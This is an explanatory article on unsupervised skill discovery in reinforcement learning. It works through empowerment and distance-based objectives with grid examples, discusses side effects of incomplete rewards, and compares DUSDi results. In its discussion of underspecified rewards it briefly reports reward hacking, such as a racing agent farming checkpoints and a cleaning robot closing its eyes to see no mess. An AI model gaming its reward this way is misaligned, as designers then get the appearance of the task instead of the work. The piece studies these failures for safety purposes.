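# Unsupervised skill discovery that controls chosen state variables and avoids side effects

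## Skills, state variables and incomplete rewards

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning, the field of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Usually a designer writes the reward first and the agent learns one task from it. In skill discovery, the agent first explores its environment without a task and learns reusable behaviours, or skills. Only later does it receive a reward and a task to use them on. Most methods train the skills to reach different outcomes, regardless of which parts of the environment change along the way. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, proposed training each skill to change a chosen part of the environment and leave the rest as it was. They argue that an agent with such skills will avoid damage that its later reward does not penalise.

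### A world with three variables

The usual model for these problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

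Picture a grid of three cells by three. The agent starts at the left end of the middle row. A plant grows in the centre cell, and a resource lies at the right end of the same row. Four actions move the agent up, down, left or right by one cell. Stepping on the centre cell destroys the plant for good, and stepping on the right-hand cell collects the resource. (This is a cut-down version of ForageWorld, a test environment from Colaço Carr and colleagues with two resources and three plants.)

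A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first move and as 0.9³ = 0.729 on the fourth.

It is more useful to write each state of this grid as a list than to number the states from 1 to 36. The list has three entries: the agent's position (nine values), whether the agent has the resource (two values), and whether the plant is intact (two values). That makes 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations, though a few, such as the agent standing on an intact plant, never occur. An MDP whose states are lists like this is a factored MDP, and each entry is a state variable.

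Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, trace the idea to work by Boutilier and others in 1995. Their running example is an administrator who looks after a network of computers, with one variable per machine, working or failed. Whether a machine fails at the next step depends on its own condition and that of its neighbours, so the transition function for any given action breaks up into a product with one short factor per variable:

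P(next state | state) = ∏ᵢ P(next value of variable i | the few variables that influence it)

Likewise, whether the plant survives the next step depends on whether it is alive now and where the agent steps, not on the resource. Guestrin and colleagues factor the state to represent it compactly, since forty machines have about a trillion joint states but only forty variables. In skill discovery, the list of variables is useful because it identifies the separate things that a skill could change or leave alone. Colaço Carr and colleagues need only this list, and their definition of a factored MDP places no restriction on how the variables influence each other.

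### Skills and the two phases of learning

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the formal notion of a skill, which it called an option. An option has an initiation set (the states in which it can start), a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping at each point. In the paper's example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. The termination condition can depend on everything that has happened since the option began, so an option can time out after, say, twenty steps. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step.

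A higher-level policy can then select options much as an ordinary policy selects actions, except that it waits for each option to finish before picking another. If an option runs for k steps, the value of what follows is multiplied by γᵏ. Sutton and colleagues showed that an MDP with a fixed set of options is a well-understood kind of decision process in which actions take varying amounts of time, so standard learning and planning algorithms work with small changes.

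They tested this on a grid of four rooms, with eight options that each take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. When the goal was a hallway, planning with these options found a complete and optimal policy in two sweeps over the states. After two sweeps, planning with single moves had reached only the cells within two moves of the goal. The options worked this well because they happened to end at the goal. In the same paper, when the goal was in the middle of a room, no plan made only of hallway options could guarantee ending there. An agent that learned with those options alone did well early on but fell behind in the long run.

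This trade-off is general. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), an overview of the field, notes that a fixed set of skills may exclude the best policy, which single actions can always express. A robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to learn the motor control again, but it may be unable to open a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. In return, the agent learns faster because it explores in longer, more coherent stretches, can trace a success or failure back to a few decisions, and can carry skills from one task to the next.

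When nobody supplies skills by hand, the agent has to discover them. Colaço Carr and colleagues split the work into two phases. In the first, the agent interacts with the environment without any reward and constructs its skills. In the second, it receives a reward and learns a high-level policy that selects among skills and single actions to maximise return. The first phase is difficult because the agent has to divide a problem into parts before it knows what the problem is. Discovery also takes computation and experience, and Klissarov and colleagues stress that the skills have to help enough on later tasks to justify both.

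### What a reward leaves out

According to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), a reward function has to specify both what completing the task means and what the agent should not do in the process. Specifying the task is often manageable, but the list of things to avoid has no natural end. If a robot should carry a box across a room without breaking the vase in its path, the designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that the robot could also harm many other things in the room, such as electrical sockets, which it could short out, and walls. A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption there for a very small gain on the task.

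Krakovna and colleagues link this to the frame problem in classical AI, the difficulty of writing down everything that an action does not change. Designers usually patch the reward each time they see something go wrong, which is tedious and misses problems nobody foresaw, including some that nobody could have foreseen at the design stage. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) observe in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that systems end up in settings unlike those in which their designers tested them, and among users whose preferences differ. They cite a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

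The proxy reward is the incomplete reward that the agent trains on, and the true reward expresses everything the designer wants. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) gives the example of a factory where the proxy rewards assembling widgets, while the true reward also accounts for spilt paint, a broken conveyor belt and injured workers. The true reward is available only in test environments, where the experimenter can supply it. In one *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) puzzle, the agent's reward covers only reaching a goal, while a separate performance function subtracts 5 if a box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, since the agent cannot undo either.

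In the three-by-three grid, the proxy reward is +1 for collecting the resource. The true reward also subtracts 1 at the moment the plant dies. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

| Route | Moves | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the plant | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Around it, by the top row | 4 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.729 |

An agent that maximises the proxy walks over the plant, because the proxy does not include the plant and the detour takes two more moves. Raising γ does not change this. At γ = 0.99, the return is 0.990 for the straight route and 0.970 for the detour, and the straight route has the higher return for every γ between 0 and 1.

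Once somebody has thought of the plant, any penalty above 0.171 makes the detour the better route. But a penalty that works for one resource value can fail for a higher one. If the resource is worth 10 instead of 1 and the penalty stays at 1, the straight route earns 9 − 1 = 8 and the detour earns 7.29. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) similarly warns that a medical treatment that must never happen should not appear only as a large negative reward, because optimisation can accept that penalty in exchange for gains elsewhere.

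### Side effects, harmful and otherwise

A side effect is generally a change that the task did not require. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, breaking eggs to make an omelette is not a side effect, but setting fire to the kitchen is. For focused skills, Colaço Carr and colleagues use a narrower, countable definition based on the variables a skill was not meant to change.

A count of changed variables is at best a proxy for harm, because not all side effects are bad. Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. If the plant in the grid were a weed, trampling it would still be a side effect, but perhaps a welcome one. Amodei and colleagues say there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. In practice, everyone rarely agrees, and *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues,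 2021) notes that a positive effect for one agent may be a negative one for another.

The definitions also differ when the task cannot be done without harm. If the top and bottom rows of the grid are walled off, the only path to the resource runs over the plant. The task then requires trampling the plant, so under the general definition this is no longer a side effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues would still call it a side effect, but an unavoidable one, like splashing pedestrians when every road to the destination has puddles. Their usage seems better here, because the plant still dies and someone still has to decide whether the resource was worth the damage.

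An underspecified reward covers some of what the designer wants and omits the rest. A reward can also encourage behavior the designer doesn't want. Turner and colleagues cite a racing agent that was rewarded for progress and learned to gather checkpoint rewards without finishing the race. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a reward for short hospital stays can encourage discharging patients too early. Exploiting such a loophole is commonly called reward hacking.

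Formal definitions do not always separate the two failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a definition from Skalse and others under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. The grid's reward is also hackable under this definition, because moving from the detour to the straight route raises the proxy return from 0.729 to 0.9 but lowers the true return from 0.729 to −0.1. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Making an agent leave things alone unless it has a reason to touch them gives some protection against omissions in the reward. It does not help with an example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes, because the robot disturbs nothing by doing so.

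### Judging skills without a reward

Phase one has no task reward, so the agent needs another measure of skill quality. Most such measures come from information theory and are based on two quantities.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a random quantity Z whose values have probabilities p, it is H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has 0. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

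I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

Here H(Z | S) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once S is known. Suppose the agent flips a fair coin to choose between two skills, one that fetches the resource and one that goes to the top left corner. Let Z be the chosen skill and S the state in which it ends. If both skills always succeed, an observer who sees the final state knows which skill ran, so the remaining uncertainty is 0 and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If both skills end in the same state, the observer learns nothing and the mutual information is 0. If each skill ends in its own target state 90% of the time and in the other skill's target state 10% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

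High mutual information therefore means that the skills reliably lead to different states, which is a reasonable notion of control. (Empowerment, the quantity behind much of this work, is the maximum mutual information an agent can achieve between its actions and the states that follow.) The fetching skill could go around the plant or over it. Either way, it ends in a state that can't be confused with the top left corner, so both versions give exactly 1 bit and mutual information doesn't favor either one.

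Suppose that in phase two the high-level policy can choose only between the careful version of the fetching skill and the trip to the corner, and is trained on the proxy reward. Fetching earns 0.729 and the corner earns nothing, so the agent fetches the resource and the plant survives, even though the reward doesn't account for the plant. This restraint comes entirely from the limited set of skills, which also kept the hallway agent from its best route. If the agent can also use single moves, the route worth 0.9 is open again, and a well-trained agent will find it. The careful skill also had to be included before there was a task or any instruction about plants. Most research on side effects adds penalties later, while the agent is learning the task. The question here is whether skills learned before the task can supply the restraint that the reward leaves out.

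## Rewarding an agent for control: empowerment and distance objectives

An agent without a task can still be rewarded for being able to bring about many different outcomes. Artificial life researchers formalised this idea as empowerment in 2005, and many skill discovery methods maximise some version of it. Several newer methods instead reward the agent for the distance it covers. Under either reward, the agent may change any part of the environment if doing so raises its score.

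### Counting the outcomes an agent can reach

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, were looking for a utility function that would suit any creature or robot. More sugar helps a bacterium, higher status helps a chimpanzee and more money helps a person, and in each case the benefit is a wider choice of things to do. They proposed measuring that choice directly:

empowerment = max I(Aⁿ; S), with the maximum over all distributions p(aⁿ)

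Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and S is the agent's sensor reading after the last one. Because the maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing action sequences, empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than on what it usually does. In information theory, this quantity is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings.

The overview *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the final state, and the mutual information equals the entropy of that state. This entropy is highest when all reachable states are equally likely.

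In the three-by-three grid with the plant in the centre, the agent starts at the left end of the middle row, and we assume that it stays where it is when it walks into the outer wall. One move can lead to four different states, so the one-step empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Two moves allow 16 action sequences but only ten different final states. In five of them, the plant is alive and the agent is in the left column or in the middle cell of the top or bottom row. In the other five, the agent has trampled the plant and is on the centre cell or one of the four cells next to it. If it is on the right-hand cell, it has also picked up the resource. The two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. If the agent could not step on the plant, it would be log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, so the ability to destroy the plant adds exactly one bit.

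This doesn't mean that an agent seeking high empowerment would rush to the plant. Once the plant is dead and the agent is back in its starting cell, two moves lead to only seven different states, or 2.81 bits. A living plant is an option, and using the option removes it. But an agent that learns skills has to practise its options. If it learns the ten outcomes as ten skills, it tramples the plant in five of them. (Some work on side effects takes the opposite approach and penalises an agent for gaining empowerment during a task.)

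Empowerment depends on what the agent perceives as well as what it can do. The companion paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* places an agent on an infinite grid where it can move in four directions or stay put. The agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits everywhere. Adding an immovable box lowers the empowerment of nearby cells slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box blocks some paths. Adding a box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 outcomes, because reaching the same cell with the box in a different place counts as a different outcome.

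When Klyubin and colleagues removed the box's position from the sensor, empowerment with the pushable box returned to 5.93 bits everywhere. The agent could still push the box, but this no longer affected the measure. A movable object therefore adds reward only if the sensor includes its position, and either way the agent loses nothing by moving it.

Computing empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation. Five actions give 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten, and in a noisy world the computation has to find the best distribution over all of them. Fixing the whole sequence in advance also underestimates control, since an agent that observes its state after each step can correct for noise. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, tested this on a grid of four rooms, 25 cells on a side, where the environment pushed the agent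 in a random direction after each step. Over 25 steps, an agent that responded to what it observed could reliably reach the equivalent of 45.9 different states, compared with 4.7 for an agent that committed to its actions in advance.

### The skill discriminator

To let the agent respond to what it observes, Gregor and colleagues replaced action sequences with skills. The agent draws a skill z with probability p(z) and follows that skill's policy, which leads it to some state s. The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the two:

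I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = E[log p(z | s)] − E[log p(z)]

E stands for the average over the skills drawn and the states they lead to. The term p(z | s), the probability that skill z was running given that the agent is in state s, is hard to compute. Bayes' rule requires knowing how likely every skill is to reach every state, and those probabilities change whenever the policy changes. The agent therefore trains a skill discriminator, q(z | s), to predict the skill from the state, and uses its prediction in place of the true probability.

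This replacement can only lower the estimate. For any state s, the average error it introduces is

Σ p(z | s) log [p(z | s) / q(z | s)]

with the sum over all skills. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and it is never negative. To see why, turn the fraction upside down and use the fact that log x is at most x − 1:

Σ p log (q / p) ≤ Σ p (q / p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 1 − 1 = 0

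Flipping the fraction back changes the sign, so the original sum is at least 0. It follows that

I(Z; S) ≥ E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)]

Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, present the bound in this way. The right-hand side is a variational lower bound, and it gets closer to the true mutual information as the discriminator improves. The agent can calculate everything in it, so the expression inside the brackets can serve as the skill reward:

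r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Training then alternates between two steps. In the first, the discriminator learns from pairs of skills and the states they led to. In the second, the policy learns through ordinary reinforcement learning to reach states from which the discriminator identifies the skill correctly.

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), the method of Gregor and colleagues, gives this reward once, for the final state. The discriminator also receives the skill's starting state. In one test, the agent learned 30 skills on a grid where a random push followed 20% of its steps, and different skills settled on different small areas.

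*Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN; Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives the reward at every state the agent visits, so the agent gets feedback throughout a long episode. DIAYN also draws all skills with equal probability. VIC can learn which skills to draw more often, but Eysenbach and colleagues found that it soon drew only a handful, because skills that were already distinct got most of the practice. Finally, DIAYN rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. Skills that stay close together would stray into each other's states when acting randomly, so this reward pushes them apart.

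A simulated two-legged runner trained with DIAYN, without any task reward, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips, and fall over. A controller that chose among DIAYN skills learned to jump hurdles and to walk a four-legged robot through a series of waypoints, two tasks on which standard methods did poorly.

### Sixteen skills and one plant

Suppose an agent has 16 equally likely skills. Its reward is log 16 + log q, where the logarithms are natural and the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

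| Probability the discriminator gives to the right skill | Reward in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 (certain and correct) | 2.77 |
| 1/2 (torn between this skill and one other) | 2.08 |
| 1/16 (no idea) | 0 |
| 1/100 (almost sure it was a different skill) | −1.83 |

A larger field, five cells by five, has a plant in the centre and 24 free cells around it, so 16 skills can each end in a different free cell. The discriminator then needs only the agent's position to identify the skill, and under VIC each skill earns the full 2.77 nats. As with the two versions of the fetching skill, a route that touches the plant earns the same reward as one that avoids it, so whether the plant survives depends on which route the agent happens to learn first.

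A smaller grid can be worse. The three-by-three grid has exactly 15 states in which the plant is alive: seven where the agent has no resource and eight where it has one. An agent with 16 skills therefore can't give each skill its own final state without killing the plant in at least one. If it spares the plant, two skills have to share a final state and get a reward of 2.08 each, which lowers the average to 2.69. If one of those two tramples the plant instead, every skill gets 2.77, so the skill reward slightly favors doing damage.

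Block-pushing experiments by Gregor and colleagues show the same tendency on a larger scale. They used a second version of their algorithm, which treats the actions themselves as the options, on a six-by-six grid with three blocks that the agent could push. After training, the agent's empowerment averaged 7.1 nats, which corresponds to about 1,200 different states. The grid has only 36 cells, so most of those states must differ in where the blocks are. The agent first learned to reach different places, and it learned to move the blocks later, once there was more to gain from moving them than from walking.

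Rewarding every state, as DIAYN does, could in theory make permanent damage more attractive. Because a trampled plant stays trampled, a skill that tramples one on its first move differs in every later state from a skill that spares it, even if both then walk through the same cells. The discriminator can use that difference for the rest of the episode.

The reward depends little on what the skills do. Its formula is the same in all of these cases, and how the agent treats the plant is a by-product of the number of skills, the size of the grid and the variables the discriminator receives.

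### Familiar states and tiny movements

The information objectives also have weaknesses unrelated to safety. One is that the agent tends to stay where it is. When it reaches a new state, the discriminator has never seen that state and probably picks the wrong skill, so the agent gets a low reward. Gregor and colleagues noticed this themselves, and *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of several methods, describes it as actively discouraging exploration.

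Campos and colleagues calculated that an agent with N skills and perfect estimates of all the probabilities receives a reward of up to log N in a familiar state but 0 in a new one. With 16 skills, the maximum is 2.77. In a maze with narrow passages, the existing methods mostly learned to visit different parts of the first room, and they got no further than a policy with random weights. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) points out that a fixed number of skills also limits the empowerment the agent can achieve, and that the right number is hard to know in advance.

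*Explore, Discover and Learn* addresses this problem by separating exploration from skill learning. The agent first obtains a wide sample of states, from an exploration policy or from existing data. A model then divides those states among the skills, and each skill learns to reach the states assigned to it. The reward for a state no longer depends on how often the agent has been there, and in the maze the skills spread well beyond the first room.

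Whether the skills keep a fragile object intact depends largely on which states are sampled in the first stage. Campos and colleagues suggest sampling all states evenly when there is no prior knowledge. The three-by-three grid has 32 possible states, and the plant is dead in 17 of them, so an agent that covered them evenly would learn mostly skills that end with a dead plant. A designer can also supply a different sample of states, such as one in which all the plants are alive. That would steer the skills towards final states with living plants, but someone has to know about the plants and collect the sample.

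The other weakness is that the reward ignores the size of the changes. With accurate sensors, 16 skills that move a robot to points one millimetre apart are as easy to identify as 16 skills that move it to points one metre apart. Rescaling the state doesn't change the mutual information, so both sets earn 2.77 nats. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged that a slight difference is enough to distinguish two skills, and hoped that random actions would push the skills further apart.

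DIAYN does not always teach an agent to move around. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained a version of DIAYN with a continuous range of skills on the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and it learned to strike different poses without going anywhere. The result depends on the set-up, since Eysenbach and colleagues had reported jumping and walking on an Ant with a fixed number of separate skills. Still, small movements are usually easier to learn than large ones, and the objective gives no extra reward for large ones.

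This weakness partly helps with avoiding side effects, because a robot that only strikes poses won't knock anything over. But such a robot will also be of little use for later tasks, so researchers set out to fix the weakness.

### Rewarding distance

Park and colleagues started from VIC's own reward. They let a skill be a vector z, and they used a learned function φ (phi) that turns each state into a vector of the same length. Suppose the discriminator predicts that z equals the displacement φ(final state) − φ(first state), give or take some normally distributed error. Writing Δφ for the displacement, the logarithm of its prediction is, up to a constant,

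−½‖z − Δφ‖² = Δφ · z − ½‖Δφ‖² − ½‖z‖²

The first term is an inner product, which is large when the displacement is long and points in the direction of z. The middle term penalises long displacements, and the last does not depend on what the agent does. The objective is therefore highest when the displacement equals z. Since φ can magnify a small movement as much as needed, the objective gives the agent no incentive to travel far.

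Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery (LSD) keeps only the inner product and adds a constraint:

maximise E[(φ(final state) − φ(first state)) · z], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

The constraint keeps the displacement in φ from exceeding the actual change in the state. Without it, φ could multiply its outputs by a million, and the agent could earn an enormous reward while barely moving. If φ returns the robot's position in metres and z points east, walking three metres east earns 3, walking three metres north earns 0, and moving one millimetre east earns 0.001. The agent can collect this reward step by step, because the displacements of the individual steps add up to the total.

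How the agent treats an object now depends on the numbers the designer uses to encode the state, which need not reflect the object's value. Suppose a robot has moved three metres and a vase next to it is either upright (0) or broken (1). If the robot also breaks the vase, the total change in the state rises from 3 to √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16, so it has little incentive to do so. If the designer had coded a broken vase as 100, the total would be about 100.04, and breaking the vase would count for far more than moving three metres.

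Robot arms are an example of the first case. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared methods on a simulated arm that could push a nearby object. With DIAYN and LSD, the arm learned to move its gripper in many directions but ignored the object, because it could cover plenty of distance by moving its own joints, which is easier to learn than pushing an object.

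Park and colleagues considered this a failure, since most useful tasks for a robot arm involve moving objects. Their replacement, controllability-aware skill discovery (CSD), keeps LSD's inner product but measures distance differently. The agent learns a model of what usually happens next under its current skills, and the less probable a transition is under that model, the greater its distance. In the simplest case, the distance for a state variable is its squared deviation from the expected next value, divided by how much the variable normally varies.

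Suppose the gripper's position typically varies by 5 cm from one step to the next, while the object, which the arm rarely touches, varies by 0.5 cm. An unexpected movement of 1 cm then counts as (1/5)² = 0.04 for the gripper and (1/0.5)² = 4 for the object, a hundred times more. As the arm gets better at pushing, the object moves more often, the model's estimate of its typical variation rises, and each push counts for less. The agent then gains more by changing whatever is still hard to change. In the experiment, CSD learned to push the object in many directions without supervision, which Park and colleagues believe no earlier method had achieved on this arm.

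CSD is the most worrying method here for objects that nobody asked the agent to move. Its distance adjusts to how much each variable varies, so it doesn't matter whether a broken vase counts as 1 or 100. But many things that rarely change in a home or a factory are things people deliberately keep as they are. The reward is the same whether an object is still because it is hard to push or because everybody is careful with it. An agent trained this way in a room with a vase has an incentive to break the vase if its current skills rarely break it.

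METRA, which Park, Rybkin and Levine introduced in 2023, measures the distance between two states by how many actions it takes to get from one to the other. It keeps LSD's inner-product objective but constrains φ to change by at most 1 between consecutive states, however much the states themselves differ. This makes the method practical with camera images, where pixel differences are a poor measure of how far apart two situations are. In experiments, simulated four-legged and humanoid robots used METRA to learn varied ways of moving directly from images.

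On the three-by-three grid, the constraint limits the reward for stepping on the plant. The agent can step on it and return to its starting cell in two moves, so the states before and after differ by at most 2 in φ. The agent could earn as much by walking to a cell two moves away. METRA therefore does not specially reward rare events. It does favour changes that take a long time, such as carrying furniture across a house or taking a machine apart. Breaking a vase in a single step earns little, so the agent has little reason to do it deliberately, but it may still break a vase that is in its way.

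### Information or distance, and over which variables

By 2023, distance methods seemed to work better than information methods, at least for simulated robots. The METRA paper attributed its method's success partly to its departure from mutual information. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2025) argued that the older mutual information framework can largely account for METRA's benefits, and used this analysis to design a simpler information-based method that performed about as well. If this argument is right, the choice of representation and how the agent learns it matter more than the choice between information and distance.

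Empowerment itself remains in use. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) applies it to groups of agents and defines it in terms very close to those of 2005. One part of its definition bears directly on side effects. The paper includes an explicit sensor, a matrix C that selects the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control. If the state lists a robot's two coordinates and the condition of a vase, the matrix

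C = [1 0 0; 0 1 0]

keeps the coordinates and drops the vase. A matrix that keeps everything gives back ordinary empowerment over the full state.

Salge and colleagues suggested in 2013 that a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on changing its location could give it a location sensor and compute empowerment from that sensor alone. Eysenbach and colleagues similarly gave DIAYN's discriminator only the Ant's centre of mass. The Ant then learned skills that moved its body around, and it did better on the waypoint task. Park and colleagues object to such restrictions in both of their papers, because someone has to choose the variables by hand and the agent then neglects every other kind of behaviour. Some of that neglect would be desirable when the aim is to avoid side effects.

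Dropping a variable from the reward does not protect it. A robot whose reward covers only its coordinates gains nothing by breaking the vase, which is an improvement on CSD, but it also loses nothing. If the vase stands on the shortest path to one of its target positions, the robot will probably go through it. Putting the vase back into the sensor would make this worse, because a broken vase would then help to tell skills apart. To keep the vase upright while the robot moves, the skill reward has to reward changes to the robot's coordinates and penalize changes to the vase.

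## Assigning skills to individual state variables

In DIAYN, the label z that selects a skill is usually a single number, and the discriminator predicts it from the whole state. Several recent methods instead make the label a list with one component for each state variable, and most of them reward the agent for how much each component influences its own variable.

Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, explain the benefit with the example of an agent that practises driving by controlling a car's speed, steering and headlights. If each skill has a single-number label, switching from skill 7 to skill 8 may change all three, so an agent that only needs the headlights on has to find a label that also preserves its speed and direction. With a label such as (3, 1, 2), it can change the last component and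 keep the first two. All the components are active at once, and a single policy receives the state and the full list and chooses one action that should serve every component.

Ten components with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 labels, and an agent that knows nothing about how the labels are related might have to try them all. If the components act independently, five trials can be enough, because each trial shows the effect of one value of every component. When some variables also depend on others, as the position of a computer mouse depends on the hand that holds it, the agent has to try combinations of values. With k values per component and at most m such influences on any variable, the number of trials grows as k^(1+m), which is 25 for five values and one influence.

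### The price of influencing other variables

The method of Hu and colleagues, Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery (DUSDi), maximises

Σᵢ [ I(Sᵢ; Zᵢ) − λ I(S₋ᵢ; Zᵢ) ]

Zᵢ is component i of the label, Sᵢ is the state variable assigned to it, and S₋ᵢ is all the other state variables. The first term is high when the value of Zᵢ can be inferred from Sᵢ. The second term is high when it can also be inferred from S₋ᵢ, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily that is penalized.

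DUSDi keeps λ below 1 because some variables cannot change on their own. Suppose a robot arm can push a cup, and the skill component assigned to the cup has five equally likely values that each send the cup to a different place. The component can then be identified from the cup's position, so their mutual information is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. But the gripper has to move with the cup, so the component can also be identified from the gripper's position, and the second term, which λ multiplies, is also 1.61. At λ = 1 the total is 0, the same as for never touching the cup, so the agent has no reason to learn to push. At λ = 0.1, the value used in all the experiments, the total is 1.61 − 0.16 = 1.45.

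This penalty is mild because the second term can never exceed the entropy of the component, so at λ = 0.1 the penalty is at most a tenth of the reward for full control. A skill that moved only the cup would score 1.61 instead of 1.45, but the agent may well learn the messier skill if the cleaner one is much harder to learn. The penalty also depends on how much information the other variables carry about the component, so a change that happens whatever value the component has adds no penalty.

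### Two discriminators for each component

DUSDi estimates the two terms with two discriminators per component. One predicts the component from its own variable, and the other predicts it from all the remaining variables. The skill reward at each step is

r = Σᵢ [ log qᵢ(zᵢ | sᵢ) − λ log q₋ᵢ(zᵢ | s₋ᵢ) ]

The entropies of the components are constant, so the formula leaves them out.

As in DIAYN, the first discriminator gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The second also gives a lower bound, but DUSDi subtracts this term, so it would need an upper bound on it to get a lower bound on the whole objective. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and keep the lower bound because upper bounds on mutual information are complicated. In the cup example, a second discriminator that has learned nothing yet gives each of the five values a probability of 1/5, so it estimates the entanglement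 at 0 nats when the true figure is 1.61. The agent receives no penalty until the discriminator improves, and it could even gain by disturbing other variables in ways that are hard for the discriminator to recognise. If both discriminators were perfect, the estimates would be exact.

Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The agent draws a random value for every component and acts on the resulting label.
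2. Both sets of discriminators learn from the recorded states and labels.
3. The agent computes the reward for each component and updates its estimates of future reward.
4. The policy learns to choose actions with a high estimated total.

With ten components, the reward is a sum of twenty terms that all fluctuate. A single value function (the agent's estimate of future reward) learned from that sum is noisy and makes it hard to tell how much reward came from each component. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so DUSDi can learn a separate value function for each component and then add them up. This made little difference in the simplest test environment. In two more complex ones, separate value functions made the first set of discriminators clearly more accurate, which means that the agent controlled the variables in more recognisable ways. Separate value functions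 also make the total network larger, but enlarging the other methods' networks to match did not help them much.

### How well the components separate

Hu and colleagues measured separation in three environments. In 2D Gunner, an agent moves around a plane, collects ammunition and shoots at targets. In Multi-Particle, one controller steers ten agents, each of which can use only its own station. In iGibson, a simulated household robot drives around a room, looks at objects and operates appliances with a remote control.

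The comparison method was a multi-channel DIAYN, which has the same split label but maximises the mutual information between the whole label and the whole state. The disentanglement score measures the degree to which each label component affects only one state variable. Completeness measures the degree to which only one component affects each variable, and informativeness measures how well the skill predicts the states that follow. The table gives averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

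| Environment | Method | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Gunner | DUSDi | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.897 |
| 2D Gunner | Multi-channel DIAYN | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.821 |
| Multi-Particle | DUSDi | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.849 |
| Multi-Particle | Multi-channel DIAYN | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.791 |
| iGibson | DUSDi | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| iGibson | Multi-channel DIAYN | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.752 |

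Splitting the skill label into components is not enough to make each component control a separate variable. The multi-channel DIAYN agent learned skills with fairly predictable results, but every component affected every variable. DUSDi both ties each component to a variable and penalises its influence on the others, so this comparison does not show how much the penalty contributes. With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, most of the improvement may come from tying components to variables.

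For the main test, each method trained for 4 million steps without a task reward. The agent then learned 13 downstream tasks, again with three seeds. A high-level policy chose a new label every 50 steps while the skills stayed fixed. In one group of tasks, the ten Multi-Particle agents had to use their stations in a prescribed order. In another, the agents received a list of indicators and had to work out which stations offered food and which offered poison. The iGibson robot had to read instructions off a screen and switch appliances on or off accordingly.

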